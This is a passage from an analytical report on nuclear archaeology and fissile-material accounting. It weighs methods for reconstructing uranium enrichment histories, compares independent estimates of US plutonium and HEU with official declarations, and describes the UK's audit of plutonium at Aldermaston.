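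In the HEU case, the feed contains about 54 g of uranium-234. Of this, 6.4 g remains in the tails and about 48 g goes into 5.5 kg of product. Uranium-234 therefore makes up nearly 0.9 percent of the HEU, compared with 0.0054 percent of the feed. In the LEU case, 7.2 g remains in the tails, compared with 6.4 g for HEU. Analysts usually express this difference as the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-234 in the tails, which is about 312 for HEU and 278 for 3 percent LEU. Fetter puts the gap at 10 to 12 percent, which a mass spectrometer could detect easily.

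Unfortunately, the uranium-234 content of natural uranium varies by about as much as the difference between tails from LEU and HEU production. Uranium-234 comes from the decay of uranium-238 by way of thorium-234 and protactinium-234. Because thorium and protactinium behave differently from uranium, natural processes can carry them away from the ore before they decay. Fetter reports that the uranium-234 content of ore differs by more than 10 percent between samples, while the uranium-235 content differs by less than a tenth of a percent. The amount of uranium-234 in the tails is practically proportional to the amount in the feed. If a plant made LEU from ore with 11 percent less uranium-234 than average, its tails would look like those of a plant that had made HEU from average ore.

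Fetter thought the method could still work if the inspector had a sample of the ore or the enriched product. A small programme would probably have used the same source of uranium throughout, so its HEU and LEU tails would still differ in uranium-234. If operators had drawn off LEU partway up the cascade while also making HEU, the uranium-234 in the tails would fall between the HEU and LEU values. An inspector could then check whether the tails were consistent with the declaration, but they would also be consistent with other production histories.

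### Sharp's test of the method

In *Applications and Limitations of Nuclear Archaeology in Uranium Enrichment Plants*, Sharp (2013) calculated how well the method would work at a small, simple plant modeled on South Africa's Y-Plant at Valindaba. The Y-Plant ran from 1979 to 1990 at an average of about 15,000 SWU per year and made both LEU and HEU. IAEA inspectors spent nearly two years trying to verify that South Africa had not made enough undeclared HEU for another weapon.

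If an inspector knows the uranium-234 and uranium-235 content of the feed and measures both in the tails, they can calculate the enrichment of the product. A 1 percent measurement error shifts the result by about one percentage point for LEU. HEU needs much more precise measurements, because the uranium-234 content of the tails changes little at high enrichments. According to Fetter, it falls by less than 2 percent as product enrichment rises from 20 to 90 percent. Laboratories can reach errors of 0.1 percent or better, and at 0.1 percent Sharp could estimate the mass of 90 percent HEU from the mass of tails to within 13 percent. For a programme that made 400 kg, that would be an error of 52 kg, or nearly two significant quantities.

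South Africa's feed came from a mixture of ores. More than twenty domestic mines produced uranium in 1980, and nobody is likely to know which ones supplied the plant in a given month. Sharp simulated 5,000 sets of tails from producing 4 percent and 93 percent enriched uranium, each with a random uranium-234 content in the feed. A hypothetical inspector assumed the feed's uranium-234 content was in the middle of the possible range, and classed the product as highly enriched if the calculation gave more than 10 percent uranium-235. With the range that the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry publishes for natural uranium, 50 to 59 parts per million, the inspector would be wrong in about a quarter of the possible cases in each direction. With a narrower range of 51 to 54 from a later study of ore samples, the inspector would always be right. So the method's value at a plant with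 unknown feed depends on how much the feed varied, and even rough knowledge of where it came from would help.

Sharp's second test uses the weight of the tails. The plant, operating at 15,000 SWU per year with 0.2 percent tails, would leave about 14.8 tonnes of tails if it made 4 percent LEU for a year and 11.5 tonnes if it made 93 percent HEU. An inspector who knew the capacity to within 10 percent could tell the two apart if the weight were exact. If the weight also had an error of 10 percent, the two ranges would overlap considerably. Sharp found that the error would have to be about 5 percent to detect 95 percent of HEU production with no more than 5 percent false alarms.

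Laboratories can work out what year tails were produced by measuring their radioactive decay products. Freshly enriched uranium leaves the plant almost free of these products, and protactinium-231 and thorium-230 then build up at known rates. In principle, this could date a tank's contents to within about a week, but Sharp warns that the technique still needs development and that taking a sample that includes the decay products may be difficult.

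### Hidden, blended and recycled tails

Either of Sharp's tests would expose a state that removed a year of HEU production from its records but left the tails in place. If the state hid the tails as well, dating would reveal a gap that it would have to explain. To claim that the plant stood idle, it would have to alter its feed and electricity records and rely on staff to stay silent. If it claimed instead that the plant made LEU that year, it would have to change fewer records, but it could not present the several tonnes of LEU it said it had made. Sharp thought the hardest scheme to detect would be taking a little HEU every year, along with a matching share of the tails. At a plant of this size, a 10 percent uncertainty in capacity would let the state hide only about 5 kg a year.

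The state could also blend the tails. Mixing two parts of HEU tails with one part of tails from 1 percent uranium gives

(2 × 6.4 + 8.3) / 3 ≈ 7.0 g of uranium-234 per tonne

which is what 4 percent LEU would leave. The mixture would weigh half as much again as the original tails, and its apparent age would lie between the ages of the two ingredients. Unless the added tails came from about the same date, and from a plant outside the declaration, an inspector could notice both discrepancies.

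Sharp concluded that tails could not verify the HEU production of the United States or Russia, although the remaining material might still be compared with parts of a declaration. Operators in both countries had blended and reused tails for commercial reasons. The US plant at Paducah supplied LEU to the plants at Oak Ridge and Portsmouth, which enriched it further. Some of Paducah's own feed was uranium recovered from reactors, which contained other isotopes as well. Operators later fed more than half of the relevant Paducah tails back through the cascades to recover more uranium-235, often mixing material from different sources, and did the same with substantial portions of the tails from the other two plants. Munitions manufacturers may have taken up to 10 percent of the US total. Converting the remaining US tails from uranium hexafluoride to a more stable oxide will probably remove the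 decay products too, and Sharp expected this to make measurements on them all but impossible within twenty years. Russia had also re-enriched much of its tails.

Hiding a significant share of the tails would be a large undertaking for a programme as big as that of the US. Fetter calculated that concealing 10 percent of US HEU production would mean hiding 100,000 tonnes. In a small programme, 25 kg of uranium-235 in 93 percent HEU corresponds to less than 5 tonnes of tails, which would fit in a single large cylinder.

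### Uranium deposits in diffusion plants

The equipment may be better evidence, since an owner cannot easily dispose of a whole plant unnoticed. Enrichment plants process uranium as uranium hexafluoride, a gas that corrodes metal and reacts with moisture to form solid uranium compounds. In a gaseous diffusion plant, pumps push the gas through porous barriers, which trap the solid particles. Philippe and Glaser estimate in *Nuclear Archaeology for Gaseous Diffusion Enrichment Plants* (2014) that plants of this type produced 57 percent of the world's HEU. All of them had shut down by June 2013.

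Workers decommissioning the French enrichment plant at Pierrelatte could not recover about 3 tonnes of uranium from the equipment. In about two and a half years of operation, a single barrier tube from the plant's lowest unit had collected 0.1 to 0.2 g of uranyl fluoride, the solid that forms when moist air leaks in. That amount is plenty for a laboratory to analyze. The ratios of uranium isotopes would show where in the cascade the tube had been, and the decay products might show when the deposit formed. Deposits from many tubes could indicate the shape of the cascade.

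However, the weight of a deposit is a poor guide to how much gas went through. Philippe and Glaser calculated that if air had leaked in at the highest rate reported for the plant, 0.13 milligrams of uranyl fluoride should collect on a tube each year. The deposits on the actual tubes had grown by 40 to 80 milligrams per year, at least 300 times faster. A deposit also may not go back to start-up, because the operator replaced every barrier in that unit in 1967 and 1968 and buried 5 million old tubes on the site.

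### Corrosion layers in centrifuge plants

PNNL returned to enrichment about twenty years after its first study and proposed six kinds of evidence from the corroded surfaces of centrifuge plants. By 2014, according to Wood and colleagues, it had completed proof-of-principle tests on two: the average isotopic composition of the corrosion layer, and how that composition changes with depth. It was developing a third, which estimates exposure time from the layer's thickness. The other three, which rely on decay products collected in the layer or driven into the rotor wall, were only concepts.

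In the depth test, the laboratory exposed a sample to two batches of depleted uranium hexafluoride with different isotopic compositions, one after the other. It then bored into the layer with an ion beam and measured the uranium released at each depth. The batches were mixed near the surface but began to separate deeper down, so a layer might preserve the order of production campaigns, at least when there were only a few. In *Rough Surface Depth Profiles for the Characterization of Real-World Corrosion and Deposition*, Naes, Willingham and colleagues describe laboratory layers grown on polished aluminium and note that industrial surfaces are less regular, which makes depth harder to measure.

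Willingham, Naes and colleagues (2015) then tested real equipment, a corroded piece of pipe from an enrichment facility, in *Secondary ion mass spectrometry signatures for verifying declarations of fissile-material production*. The corrosion layer had the same isotopic composition down to about 23.5 micrometres, with 0.0116 ± 0.0019 atoms of uranium-235 for each atom of uranium-238. Natural uranium has about 0.0073, so the gas in the pipe had been slightly enriched, to roughly 1.1 percent uranium-235. Such gas could have been in a pipe low in an HEU cascade or in an LEU plant. Because the layer was uniform, the test also could not show whether the method can tell one production campaign from another outside the laboratory.

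None of this has produced an estimate of how much uranium went through a plant. Wood and colleagues warn that corrosion layers may stop growing, after which further production would add nothing to them. A cumulative estimate would also depend on very small numbers of atoms. Wood and colleagues consider the problem harder than the equivalent one for plutonium.

### Radiation damage in plastic seals

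In *Measuring Very Low Radiation Doses in PTFE for Nuclear Forensic Enrichment Reconstruction* (2021), Connick, Hirst and colleagues object that corrosion layers need delicate handling and vary with temperature and moisture. Their group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology instead studied PTFE (Teflon), which plants can use for gaskets between pipes. Uranium in the gas emits alpha particles, which penetrate about 20 micrometres into the plastic and break its long molecules. Shorter molecules crystallise more readily, so irradiated PTFE gives off more heat as it solidifies after a laboratory melts it.

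Uranium-234 produces about 97 percent of the alpha particles from weapons-grade uranium, since it decays thousands of times faster than uranium-235. The number that reach each square centimetre of pipe wall per year is

flux = (D/4) × N × Σ f<sub>i</sub> × ln 2 / t<sub>i</sub>

where D is the diameter of the pipe and N the number of gas molecules per cubic centimetre. For each isotope, f<sub>i</sub> is its share of the uranium and t<sub>i</sub> its half-life. Connick and colleagues assumed a pipe 5 cm wide, with gas at about a fifteenth of atmospheric pressure, and about 1 percent uranium-234 in 93 percent HEU. The uranium-234 then contributes about 6 × 10¹⁰ alpha particles per square centimetre in a year.

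The team bought PTFE film, cut small discs from it and used an accelerator to fire helium ions, which are the same as alpha particles, at them. It irradiated twelve discs at each of four doses and left twenty unirradiated. The unirradiated film gave off 18.9 joules per gram when it solidified. The team fitted a curve to the results and used it to calculate that film would give off 20.5 joules per gram after a year's exposure to uranium enriched to 5 percent, 22.9 for 20 percent and 27.3 for 90 percent. These values differ by more than chance variation between discs would explain.

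One gasket cannot distinguish a little HEU from a lot of LEU, but the team estimates that a plant would have to make about 280 times as much 5 percent uranium to leave the same dose as a given amount of 90 percent uranium. An owner who attributed the dose to LEU would have to account for all of that material. Gaskets from several points in the cascade could tell the two apart without relying on the owner's account. The team also cut irradiated PTFE into slices about a micrometre thick and found the damage in the first 20 micrometres, with undamaged plastic behind it. This could help detect forgery, because a simple ion beam would damage the plastic in a different pattern from a gas that emits particles in all directions.

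The experiment did not reproduce the conditions in an enrichment plant. The helium ions all had the same energy and came from one direction, and the team only simulated the pattern that gas would leave. No sample touched uranium hexafluoride. The heat released varied even across a single sheet of new PTFE, so the team cut its main samples from a strip less than 4 cm wide. In an old plant, the undamaged plastic deeper in the same gasket would have to serve as the comparison. An inspector would also need to know the gas pressure and pipe size over the years, and have some assurance that the gasket was original. The paper's claim to detect less than one weapon's worth of HEU depends on the modelled plant.

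Later work tried steel, which is harder to avoid in a plant than PTFE. *A Proof of Principle Nuclear Forensics Technique for Determining 235U Enrichment* examined sections of storage cylinders that had held natural uranium hexafluoride, looking for chemical traces and radiation damage in the outer oxide. The cylinders had never held HEU, so the study could not test whether the method would detect it. Research on reactors has also moved beyond their permanent structures. *Towards inferring reactor operations from high-level waste* (Jung, Figueroa and Göttsche, 2024) simulated reconstructing a reactor's history from its reprocessing waste.

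### Capacity, electricity and operating records

An analyst without any physical samples can still fall back on a plant's capacity and running time. At Pierrelatte, Philippe and Glaser used published figures for the unit that made the final product: 1,150 stages, the flow through them and how well each stage separated the isotopes. These gave about 580 kg of 90 percent HEU per year. Some of the oldest compressors had run for 200,000 hours by June 1995, and the plant closed a year later after roughly another 5,150 hours, so

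580 kg/year × 205,150 hours / 8,766 hours per year ≈ 13.6 tonnes

Philippe and Glaser estimate 14 ± 2 tonnes, while earlier estimates were 35 ± 5 tonnes. The 21-tonne difference is more than 700 significant quantities and far exceeds both uncertainties. The lower figure assumes that the plant did not also deliver uranium enriched to 25 percent, for which they found no evidence. Their separate model of the whole cascade gave a capacity of about 111,000 SWU per year, which they say may be too low, while an earlier estimate was 300,000. Outsiders could disagree about the plant's capacity by a factor of almost three because the owner kept the detailed figures secret.

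Electricity records can help check how long a plant ran. Pierrelatte's lowest unit had 480 stages with compressors of 150 kilowatts, so it would draw 72 megawatts and use about 630 million kilowatt-hours in a full year. A bill for half that amount would suggest that the unit had run for half the year, or that only half of its stages had run. Converting electricity into SWU also requires knowing how efficient the machines were. Centrifuges use far less electricity than diffusion plants, so their consumption is harder to distinguish from the rest of the site's. Sharp doubted that anyone could establish a plant's capacity to within 10 percent from evidence that the owner could not have falsified. It might be possible to check that all the surviving records agreed with a declared capacity.

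Even an exact total leaves open how the operator divided the work between HEU and LEU. With 0.2 percent tails,

W = 236 × P<sub>HEU</sub> + 4.3 × P<sub>LEU</sub>

where the products are kilograms of 93 percent and 3 percent uranium. A plant with 15,000 SWU per year could make 64 kg of HEU, or 3.5 tonnes of LEU, or a mixture. Each tonne of LEU that the owner falsely claims to have made frees enough separative work for about 18 kg of HEU.

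Feed records provide a second constraint. At the same 0.2 percent tails, a year of HEU production would use about 11.6 tonnes of feed, and a year of making 4 percent LEU would use 17 tonnes. But if the operator made HEU and left 0.3 percent uranium-235 in the tails, the plant would need 16.9 tonnes, almost the same as for the LEU. An inspector who had only the totals for separative work and feed could not tell these two histories apart, and would still have to measure the tails. In Russia's case, uncertainty about total separative work is the larger problem. Wood and colleagues attribute to it about 100 of the 120 tonnes of uncertainty in the country's HEU estimate.

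Operators of plants that still run could save later inspectors much of this work. Sharp suggests they keep samples of feed and tails, seal the tails containers, avoid mixing material from different years, and record how many machines were running and how much power they used. He also recommends measuring old tails before putting them back through a cascade.

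## How close did independent estimates come to the United States declarations?

Analysts outside the US government estimated its plutonium and HEU production from operating data, without taking samples. The data had come out piecemeal in letters, budget hearings and environmental reports. In 1996 the Department of Energy, which owned the weapons plants, published its own plutonium account, which can be compared with the analysts' plutonium estimates.

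Two groups produced most of the independent estimates. In *The U.S. Nuclear Stockpile* (1982), Arkin, Cochran and Hoenig pieced together the composition of the stockpile from open sources. They noted that much official data on the weapons was already public, but that the size of the fissile material stockpiles was conspicuously missing. They later gathered data on the production sites for a volume of their *Nuclear Weapons Databook*.

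The second group wanted to know whether the superpowers could verify a ban on further production. In *Stopping the Production of Fissile Materials for Weapons*, Albright, Levi and von Hippel (1985) argued that inspectors would need to detect only violations that added more than 1 percent a year to a stockpile, which required knowing roughly how big the stockpiles were. They estimated that the US weapons stockpile held about 100 tonnes of plutonium and at least 500 tonnes of weapon-grade uranium. Von Hippel, Albright and Levi (1986) published the full calculation, with the error in each step, in *Quantities of Fissile Materials in US and Soviet Nuclear Weapons Arsenals*.

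### Plutonium from heat and from waste

For their plutonium estimate, von Hippel and colleagues refined the rule of thumb that a reactor makes one gram of plutonium per megawatt-day of heat. They assumed that the water-cooled graphite reactors at Hanford produced 0.92 grams of plutonium per gram of uranium-235 fissioned, with an error of 5 percent. Some of the new plutonium fissions before workers remove the fuel, which adds heat but leaves less plutonium to recover. Allowing for this gave them 0.86 grams of weapon-grade plutonium per megawatt-day. They applied the same figure to the heavy-water reactors at Savannah River, the second production site.

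The Department of Energy had recently released the heat output of both sites. The *Databook* team filled in the first years at Hanford by assuming that each early reactor ran at 70 percent of its 250-megawatt rating. The totals were 57.2 terawatt-days for the eight original Hanford reactors and 57.5 for Savannah River through 1983, so

(57.2 + 57.5) × 0.86 ≈ 99 tonnes

with an error of 5 tonnes. The calculation leaves out Hanford's ninth reactor, N, which until the early 1980s made mostly fuel-grade plutonium. Plutonium-240 makes up less than 7 percent of weapon-grade plutonium and between 7 and 19 percent of fuel-grade.

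The team calculated the stock from its production estimate by first adding a tonne of plutonium imported from Britain and a tonne of fuel-grade plutonium that the department had upgraded by blending. It then deducted 4 tonnes for neutrons that had made tritium instead of plutonium, 1 for other isotopes, 2 for process losses, 3 for nuclear tests and 1 for miscellaneous uses. This gave an estimated stock of 90 ± 7 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium at the beginning of 1984.

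The tritium deduction was the hardest to estimate. The *Databook* team had examined Savannah River's routine releases of tritium into the environment. In fiscal year 1958 the site released 1.08 million curies per terawatt-day of reactor heat, about five times the rate of two years later, which suggested that some reactors had been making tritium for weapons. The team estimated that such campaigns could have produced up to 115 kg by the end of 1983. The neutrons that make one gram of tritium could have made 72 grams of weapon-grade plutonium, so 115 kg of tritium corresponds to about 8 tonnes of plutonium. Von Hippel and colleagues deducted half of that, with an error of 4 tonnes either way.

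They also had an older estimate, made before they had the heat records. Fission produces strontium-90 and caesium-137 in known proportions, and both have half-lives of about thirty years. Reprocessing plants separate them from the plutonium and leave them in waste tanks. By the team's reckoning, each gram of weapon-grade plutonium comes with about 7.5 curies of the two isotopes. The tanks at Hanford held about 250 million curies at the start of 1974, after roughly a quarter of the original amount had decayed. Hence

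250 million ÷ 0.75 ÷ 7.5 ≈ 44 million grams, or 44 tonnes

The same reasoning gave 48 to 51 tonnes for Savannah River. After subtracting 3.5 tonnes for waste from the N Reactor, the team estimated total weapon-grade production at 87 to 95 tonnes. This is fairly close to the 99 ± 5 tonnes estimated from reactor heat, which was not corrected for neutrons that went into making tritium.

### HEU from separative work

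For HEU, the government had published the separative work that its enrichment plants did each year and the share of uranium-235 left in their tails. It had also disclosed that all the uranium in US weapons dated from 1944 to 1964. By the middle of 1964 the plants had done about 157 million SWU. At 0.3 percent tails, close to the US level in the early 1960s, a kilogram of 93.5 percent HEU takes about 201 SWU, and

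157 million SWU ÷ 201 SWU/kg ≈ 780,000 kg, or 780 tonnes

Von Hippel and colleagues calculated year by year and got 775 tonnes if weapons production had stopped in July 1964, and 740 tonnes if it had stopped in January 1964. They used 758 ± 18 tonnes as their estimate.

Von Hippel and colleagues then corrected for the reuse of tails, a practice that later made US tails hard to interpret. In the mid-1950s the plants seemed to need more uranium than the government was buying, and the tails were unusually depleted. The *Databook* team inferred that operators had fed old tails back through the cascades, which takes more separative work per kilogram of product. This could have reduced HEU production by up to 26 tonnes. Von Hippel and colleagues deducted 13 ± 13 tonnes, leaving an estimate of 745 ± 22 tonnes.

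Before 1964, uncertainty about how US enrichment plants split their work between HEU and LEU mattered little, because there were few civil power reactors to supply. Low-enriched fuel for production and power reactors had used only enough enrichment work to make about 23 tonnes of HEU, or 3 percent of the total.

The uses of the remaining 722 tonnes were harder to establish:

| Use of the HEU | Estimate (tonnes) |
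|---|---|
| Fuel for Savannah River reactors, including needs to 1989 | 41 |
| Research and other civil reactors, including needs to 1989 | 25 |
| Nuclear tests | 20 |
| Naval reactor fuel supplied by 1964 | 11 |
| Transfers to Britain and France for military use | 6 |
| Left over | 619 ± 31 |

Some of these estimates rest on thin evidence. Admiral Rickover, who ran the navy's reactor programme, had told Congress how many reactor cores the navy had bought but gave no quantity of uranium. Von Hippel and colleagues worked out the amount per core from 1959 hearings that described a submarine core, containing 40 kg of uranium-235, that the United States might offer France. They assumed that the 700 or so tests had used up about 3 percent of the stock, or about 28 kg per test, since that was the ratio of tests to warheads.

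Finally, the team allowed 2 or 3 percent for process losses and guessed that the government held a further 50 ± 50 tonnes for purposes other than weapons. That brought the estimate to 550 ± 60 tonnes in weapons or available for them. The guess was the largest source of uncertainty, and without it the error would have been about 31 tonnes instead of 60. The *Databook* team did a similar calculation and preferred 500 tonnes.

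### What the department published

In December 1993 the Department of Energy declassified its plutonium holdings at eight sites, which came to 33.5 tonnes. The same year, Albright, Frans Berkhout and William Walker published *World Inventory of Plutonium and Highly Enriched Uranium 1992*, which extended this kind of accounting beyond the superpowers. The full US account, the department's *Plutonium: The First 50 Years*, came out in February 1996. It added the 66.1 tonnes in warheads and at the Pantex plant in Texas, and gave a total of 99.5 tonnes.

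The Department of Energy's chapter *Plutonium Acquisitions* reports that production reactors made 103.4 tonnes of plutonium between 1944 and 1994. Hanford made 67.4 tonnes, of which 54.5 were weapon-grade, and Savannah River made 36.1 tonnes, which the department describes as "primarily" weapon-grade. Another chapter, *DOE Facilities*, lists the stock on 30 September 1994 as 85.0 tonnes of weapon-grade, 13.2 of fuel-grade and 1.3 of reactor-grade plutonium, which contains more plutonium-240 than fuel-grade.

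The department calculated its plutonium stock from production by a subtraction like the one analysts use. It added plutonium from other reactors, industry and foreign countries to its production, giving 111.4 tonnes, then subtracted 9.2 tonnes of recorded removals, such as tests and waste, and an inventory difference of 2.8 tonnes. *The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944–2009*, a 2012 update, kept production at 103.4 tonnes but lowered the stock to 95.4 tonnes, mainly because the department had reclassified residues as waste. The corresponding report on uranium, *Highly Enriched Uranium: Striking a Balance*, did not come out until 2006.

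### Like with like

Several of these numbers resemble one another by coincidence. The 1986 heat calculation gave 99 tonnes, close to the declared stock of 99.5 tonnes, but the first figure is weapon-grade production and the second is a stock of all grades, including material from the N Reactor and from Britain. Declared production of 103.4 tonnes also falls within the 99 ± 5 range, but it includes 12.9 tonnes of lower-grade plutonium from Hanford. Two papers by Wood and colleagues give US weapon-grade production as 90.5 tonnes and 99.5 tonnes, but the second figure is the total stock.

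The department's text gives no weapon-grade total for Savannah River. Weapon-grade production at the two sites was at most 90.6 tonnes, which assumes that all 36.1 tonnes from Savannah River were weapon-grade. The table compares each estimate with the nearest declared figure. Albright and colleagues published the 100-tonne estimate in 1985, and all the others are from 1986.

| Quantity | Estimate (tonnes) | Stated error | Declared (tonnes) | Gap |
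|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon-grade plutonium made, from reactor heat | 99 | ± 5 | at most 90.6 | at least 9% high |
| The same, less tritium and other isotopes | 94 | about ± 6.5, combining the stated errors | at most 90.6 | at least 4% high |
| Weapon-grade plutonium made, from waste | 87–95 | the range itself | at most 90.6 | about zero at the midpoint |
| Weapon-grade plutonium stock, 1985 estimate | about 100 | none | 85.0 in 1994 | 18% high |
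| Weapon-grade plutonium stock at start of 1984 | 90 | ± 7 | 85.0 in 1994 | 6% high |
| HEU sent to Britain | 6 | ± 3 | 7.5 | 20% low |
| HEU in weapons or available for them | 550 | ± 60 | about 740 in all uses | not comparable |

The 1986 estimates appear to have been close. The declared stock lies inside the stated range, and so does the production ceiling after the deduction for tritium. For tests, a smaller item, von Hippel and colleagues allowed 3 ± 1 tonnes, and the department later reported 3.4 tonnes for tests and wartime use together.

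But the estimates for the two sites had large errors, which largely offset each other in the totals. For Savannah River, the heat calculation gave 49.4 tonnes, or about 44 after the deductions for tritium and other isotopes. The department declared 36.1 tonnes, and its figure covers five more years, to 1988, so the estimate was at least 8 tonnes too high. For Hanford, the estimate was 49.2 tonnes and the declared figure was 54.5, partly because the declaration includes weapon-grade plutonium from the N reactor, which the estimate left out.

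The waste method's error at Savannah River was in the same direction and even larger. Both methods count fissions, and neither shows what the spare neutrons made. At Hanford that mattered little. According to Westinghouse Hanford's *Plutonium and tritium produced in the Hanford Site production reactors*, a 1994 report by one of the department's contractors, the site made only 10.6 kg of tritium in all, which reduced its plutonium output by less than a tonne. Savannah River was the main source of tritium, and the department lists more than half a dozen other isotopes that the site's reactors produced.

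The deduction for tritium may also have been too small, because it covered only campaigns in which a reactor was devoted to tritium. The *Databook* estimated that Savannah River also made tritium alongside plutonium, at 0.002 grams per megawatt-day, or another 115 kg over 57.5 terawatt-days. If every neutron used to make this tritium would otherwise have made plutonium, the loss would be 8.3 tonnes, and the Savannah River estimate would fall from 44.4 to 36.1 tonnes, the declared figure. The exact match must be partly luck, because the two figures have different end dates, but the size of the correction is about right.

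The stock comparison also looks better than it should because the estimate is for January 1984 and the declaration is for September 1994. Savannah River kept producing plutonium until 1988, and the N reactor, by then converted to weapon-grade production, ran until January 1987. Blending had also turned 2.8 tonnes of fuel-grade plutonium into weapon-grade by 1990, and the 1986 estimate had counted only about 1 tonne of this. Removing the other 1.8 tonnes from the declared stock leaves 83.2 tonnes, barely above the bottom of the estimated range of 83 to 97. If the reactors added more than a few hundred kilograms beyond what tests and waste removed, the 1984 stock was below that range. They probably did, since von Hippel and colleagues expected Savannah River to run at about 2 terawatt-days a year, enough to produce over a tonne of plutonium a year even at the low yield that the declaration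 implies.

### Why HEU is harder to compare

Independent analysts knew more about HEU production than about plutonium production. They had yearly figures for separative work and tails, almost all the work had gone into one product, and the stated error in their production estimate was only 3 percent. But HEU had far more uses than plutonium. Submarines, research reactors and Savannah River all burned it, and the government reported these uses less fully than the enrichment work. The stated error therefore grew to 11 percent for the weapons stock, compared with 8 percent for plutonium.

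No later figure is directly comparable with that stock. Wood and colleagues' figure of roughly 740 tonnes is 190 tonnes more than the 1986 estimate, but it covers HEU of every enrichment and in every use. The 1986 estimate covers only HEU in weapons or available for them, so it leaves out the 50 tonnes that von Hippel and colleagues assumed were in other stocks and all the HEU that the plants made for the navy after 1964. Von Hippel's team separately put the navy's uranium-235 for 1965 to 1980 at 60 ± 30 tonnes, and by the mid-1980s the navy was ordering almost 5 tonnes a year. These omissions could account for much of the 190 tonnes, though submarines have since burned some of the fuel.

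One HEU figure allows a direct check. The Department of Energy reported sending Britain 7.5 tonnes of HEU between 1959 and 1980 in exchange for plutonium. The 1986 estimate was 6 ± 3 tonnes, a range that includes the declared figure. This is a weak test, because the range allows an error of 50 percent either way and the transfer was only about 1 percent of the stock.

### How independent were the estimates?

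Independent analysts did their own calculations, using government data. A Department of Energy official sent the *Databook* team Hanford's annual heat output for 1951 to 1971 in a letter. The figures for Savannah River came from a site report on radioactive releases and from congressional hearings. The department or its predecessors had also published the separative work, the uranium purchases and the contents of the waste tanks. In 1980 the department released some production figures for uranium enriched to 93.15 percent. None of these sources gave a total for weapons, but together they contained most of the data needed to calculate one.

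The two groups were not independent of each other either, because von Hippel and colleagues took the heat records, the tails figures and the tritium estimates from a draft of the *Databook*. The two groups' similar answers show that they handled the same inputs in similar ways.

The team tried one check that covered the whole system. From 1944 to 1971 the government bought about 250,000 tonnes of natural uranium containing some 1,780 tonnes of uranium-235, and the uranium-235 in all the estimated products, fuel and tails should add up to that amount. HEU made before 1965 and its tails would account for about 890 tonnes, half the total. The check would have exposed a very large error in the HEU estimate, but it could not have detected an error of 20 tonnes, because the figure for naval fuel alone had an error of 30 tonnes.

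The official account drew on similar records. The Department of Energy compiled it from paper records going back to the early 1940s and from a database that began in the late 1960s. The department noted in 1996 that the database's contents had changed over the years as measurements improved and accounting rules became stricter. In the Hanford report, Westinghouse checked the headquarters figures against separate calculations and operating data, and found that they agreed. This was a useful check on the bookkeeping, but Westinghouse was a contractor working for the department and used the site's own data. If operators had falsified a reactor's power log, both the declaration and the outside estimate could have repeated the error.

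In 2012 the department acknowledged uncertainty about how much plutonium the plants had produced, processed and discarded, especially before 1970, when measurements were poorer. Its figure for plutonium in waste rose from 3.9 to 9.7 tonnes between the two reports. Newly discarded material accounts for 4.4 tonnes of the increase, and most of the rest comes from better estimates of old waste. The Institute for Policy Studies' *Plutonium Wastes from the US Nuclear Weapons Complex* gave a preliminary estimate of 12.7 tonnes discarded at production sites from 1944 to 2009. The department's account omits small quantities that the United States received from foreign governments under military agreements, because those transactions remain classified.

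No outside body has verified any of these declarations. Sampling the graphite from Hanford's reactors could provide a physical check on the 67.4 tonnes made there, at least as a total for all grades of plutonium. Savannah River, where the outside estimates were furthest from the declared figure, has no graphite to sample because its reactors used heavy water.

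## What did the United Kingdom find when it audited its own stocks?

The United Kingdom found that it had more plutonium than its records could account for, and later found the same for highly enriched uranium. The United States, which had audited its plutonium a few years earlier, had 2.8 tonnes less than its records implied.

Before 1998 the British government published yearly figures for its civil plutonium but none for its military stocks. Hansard (1992) records a defence minister refusing to say whether Britain was still exchanging plutonium for American HEU, and in Hansard (1995) another minister said that the government did not comment on military stocks. The Strategic Defence Review, a general review of defence policy published in July 1998, put the military stocks at 7.6 tonnes of plutonium, 21.9 tonnes of HEU and 15,000 tonnes of other uranium. The defence secretary repeated these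 figures in Hansard (2002). In the review, the government also promised a historical account of how the material had come about.

Only about 3.5 tonnes of the plutonium was weapon-grade. The other 4.1 tonnes was reactor-grade material at Sellafield, the reprocessing site in north-west England. According to Hansard (2000), the ministry brought this reactor-grade plutonium under international safeguards in July and August 1998. The ministry later explained that it had kept inspectors away from the material, which it never wanted for weapons, to avoid revealing how much weapon-grade plutonium it had made. The reactors at Calder Hall and Chapelcross had made both grades, so anyone who knew what they could produce and how much reactor-grade plutonium they had made could have estimated the weapon-grade output.

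### Plutonium through Aldermaston

The historical account, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Plutonium and Aldermaston* (2000), follows plutonium into and out of Aldermaston, the site that has made the fissile parts of every British warhead. It does not cover the earlier steps or give the total that British reactors made, because nobody had compiled the reactors' discharge records and the reprocessing records lacked the necessary detail. Sellafield had put civil and military fuel through the same plant and credited each customer with plutonium according to how much of its fuel was reprocessed that year.

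Staff had recorded each transfer of plutonium between sites. The auditors worked mainly from Sellafield's annual accounts and delivery records, and compared them with Aldermaston's receipts where those survived. The original papers for Sellafield's early transfers no longer existed, but the annual accounts listed the quantities. For years when Aldermaston's accounts were missing, the auditors reconstructed them from movement orders and other documents. A few early records did not name the sender, so the auditors listed that plutonium separately. They also had to avoid counting plutonium twice, because until 1985 Aldermaston sent residues back to Sellafield, which recovered the plutonium and delivered it again.

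| Plutonium at Aldermaston, 1952 to 31 March 1999 | Tonnes |
|---|---|
| Received from British sites | 15.99 |
| Received from the United States | 0.47 |
| Received from unidentified sites | 0.37 |
| **Total received** | **16.83** |
| Sent to British sites | 7.50 |
| Sent to the United States under barter agreements | 5.37 |
| Sent to the United States, other | 0.47 |
| Used in nuclear tests | 0.20 |
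| Waste | 0.07 |
| **Total removed** | **13.61** |
| Expected stock | 3.22 |
| Measured stock | 3.51 |

The ministry defines the inventory difference as the measured stock minus the book stock, so

3.51 − (16.83 − 13.61) = +0.29 tonnes

The plus sign means that more plutonium was on hand than expected from the records. The ministry trusted the measured figure, which came from modern accounting, and attributed the discrepancy to the old records.

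The ministry expressed the 0.29-tonne discrepancy as 1.7 percent of the plutonium received. That total includes some plutonium that passed through more than once, which lowers the percentage. Leaving out the 3.93 tonnes that went back to Sellafield raises the share to 2.2 percent, and the discrepancy is 9 percent of the expected stock. It equals about 36 IAEA significant quantities. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Global Fissile Material Report 2010* (2010), by an independent group of arms-control experts, assumes 4 kg of plutonium per British warhead. At that rate, the discrepancy would supply about 70 warheads, compared with Britain's declared maximum of 225 in 2010.

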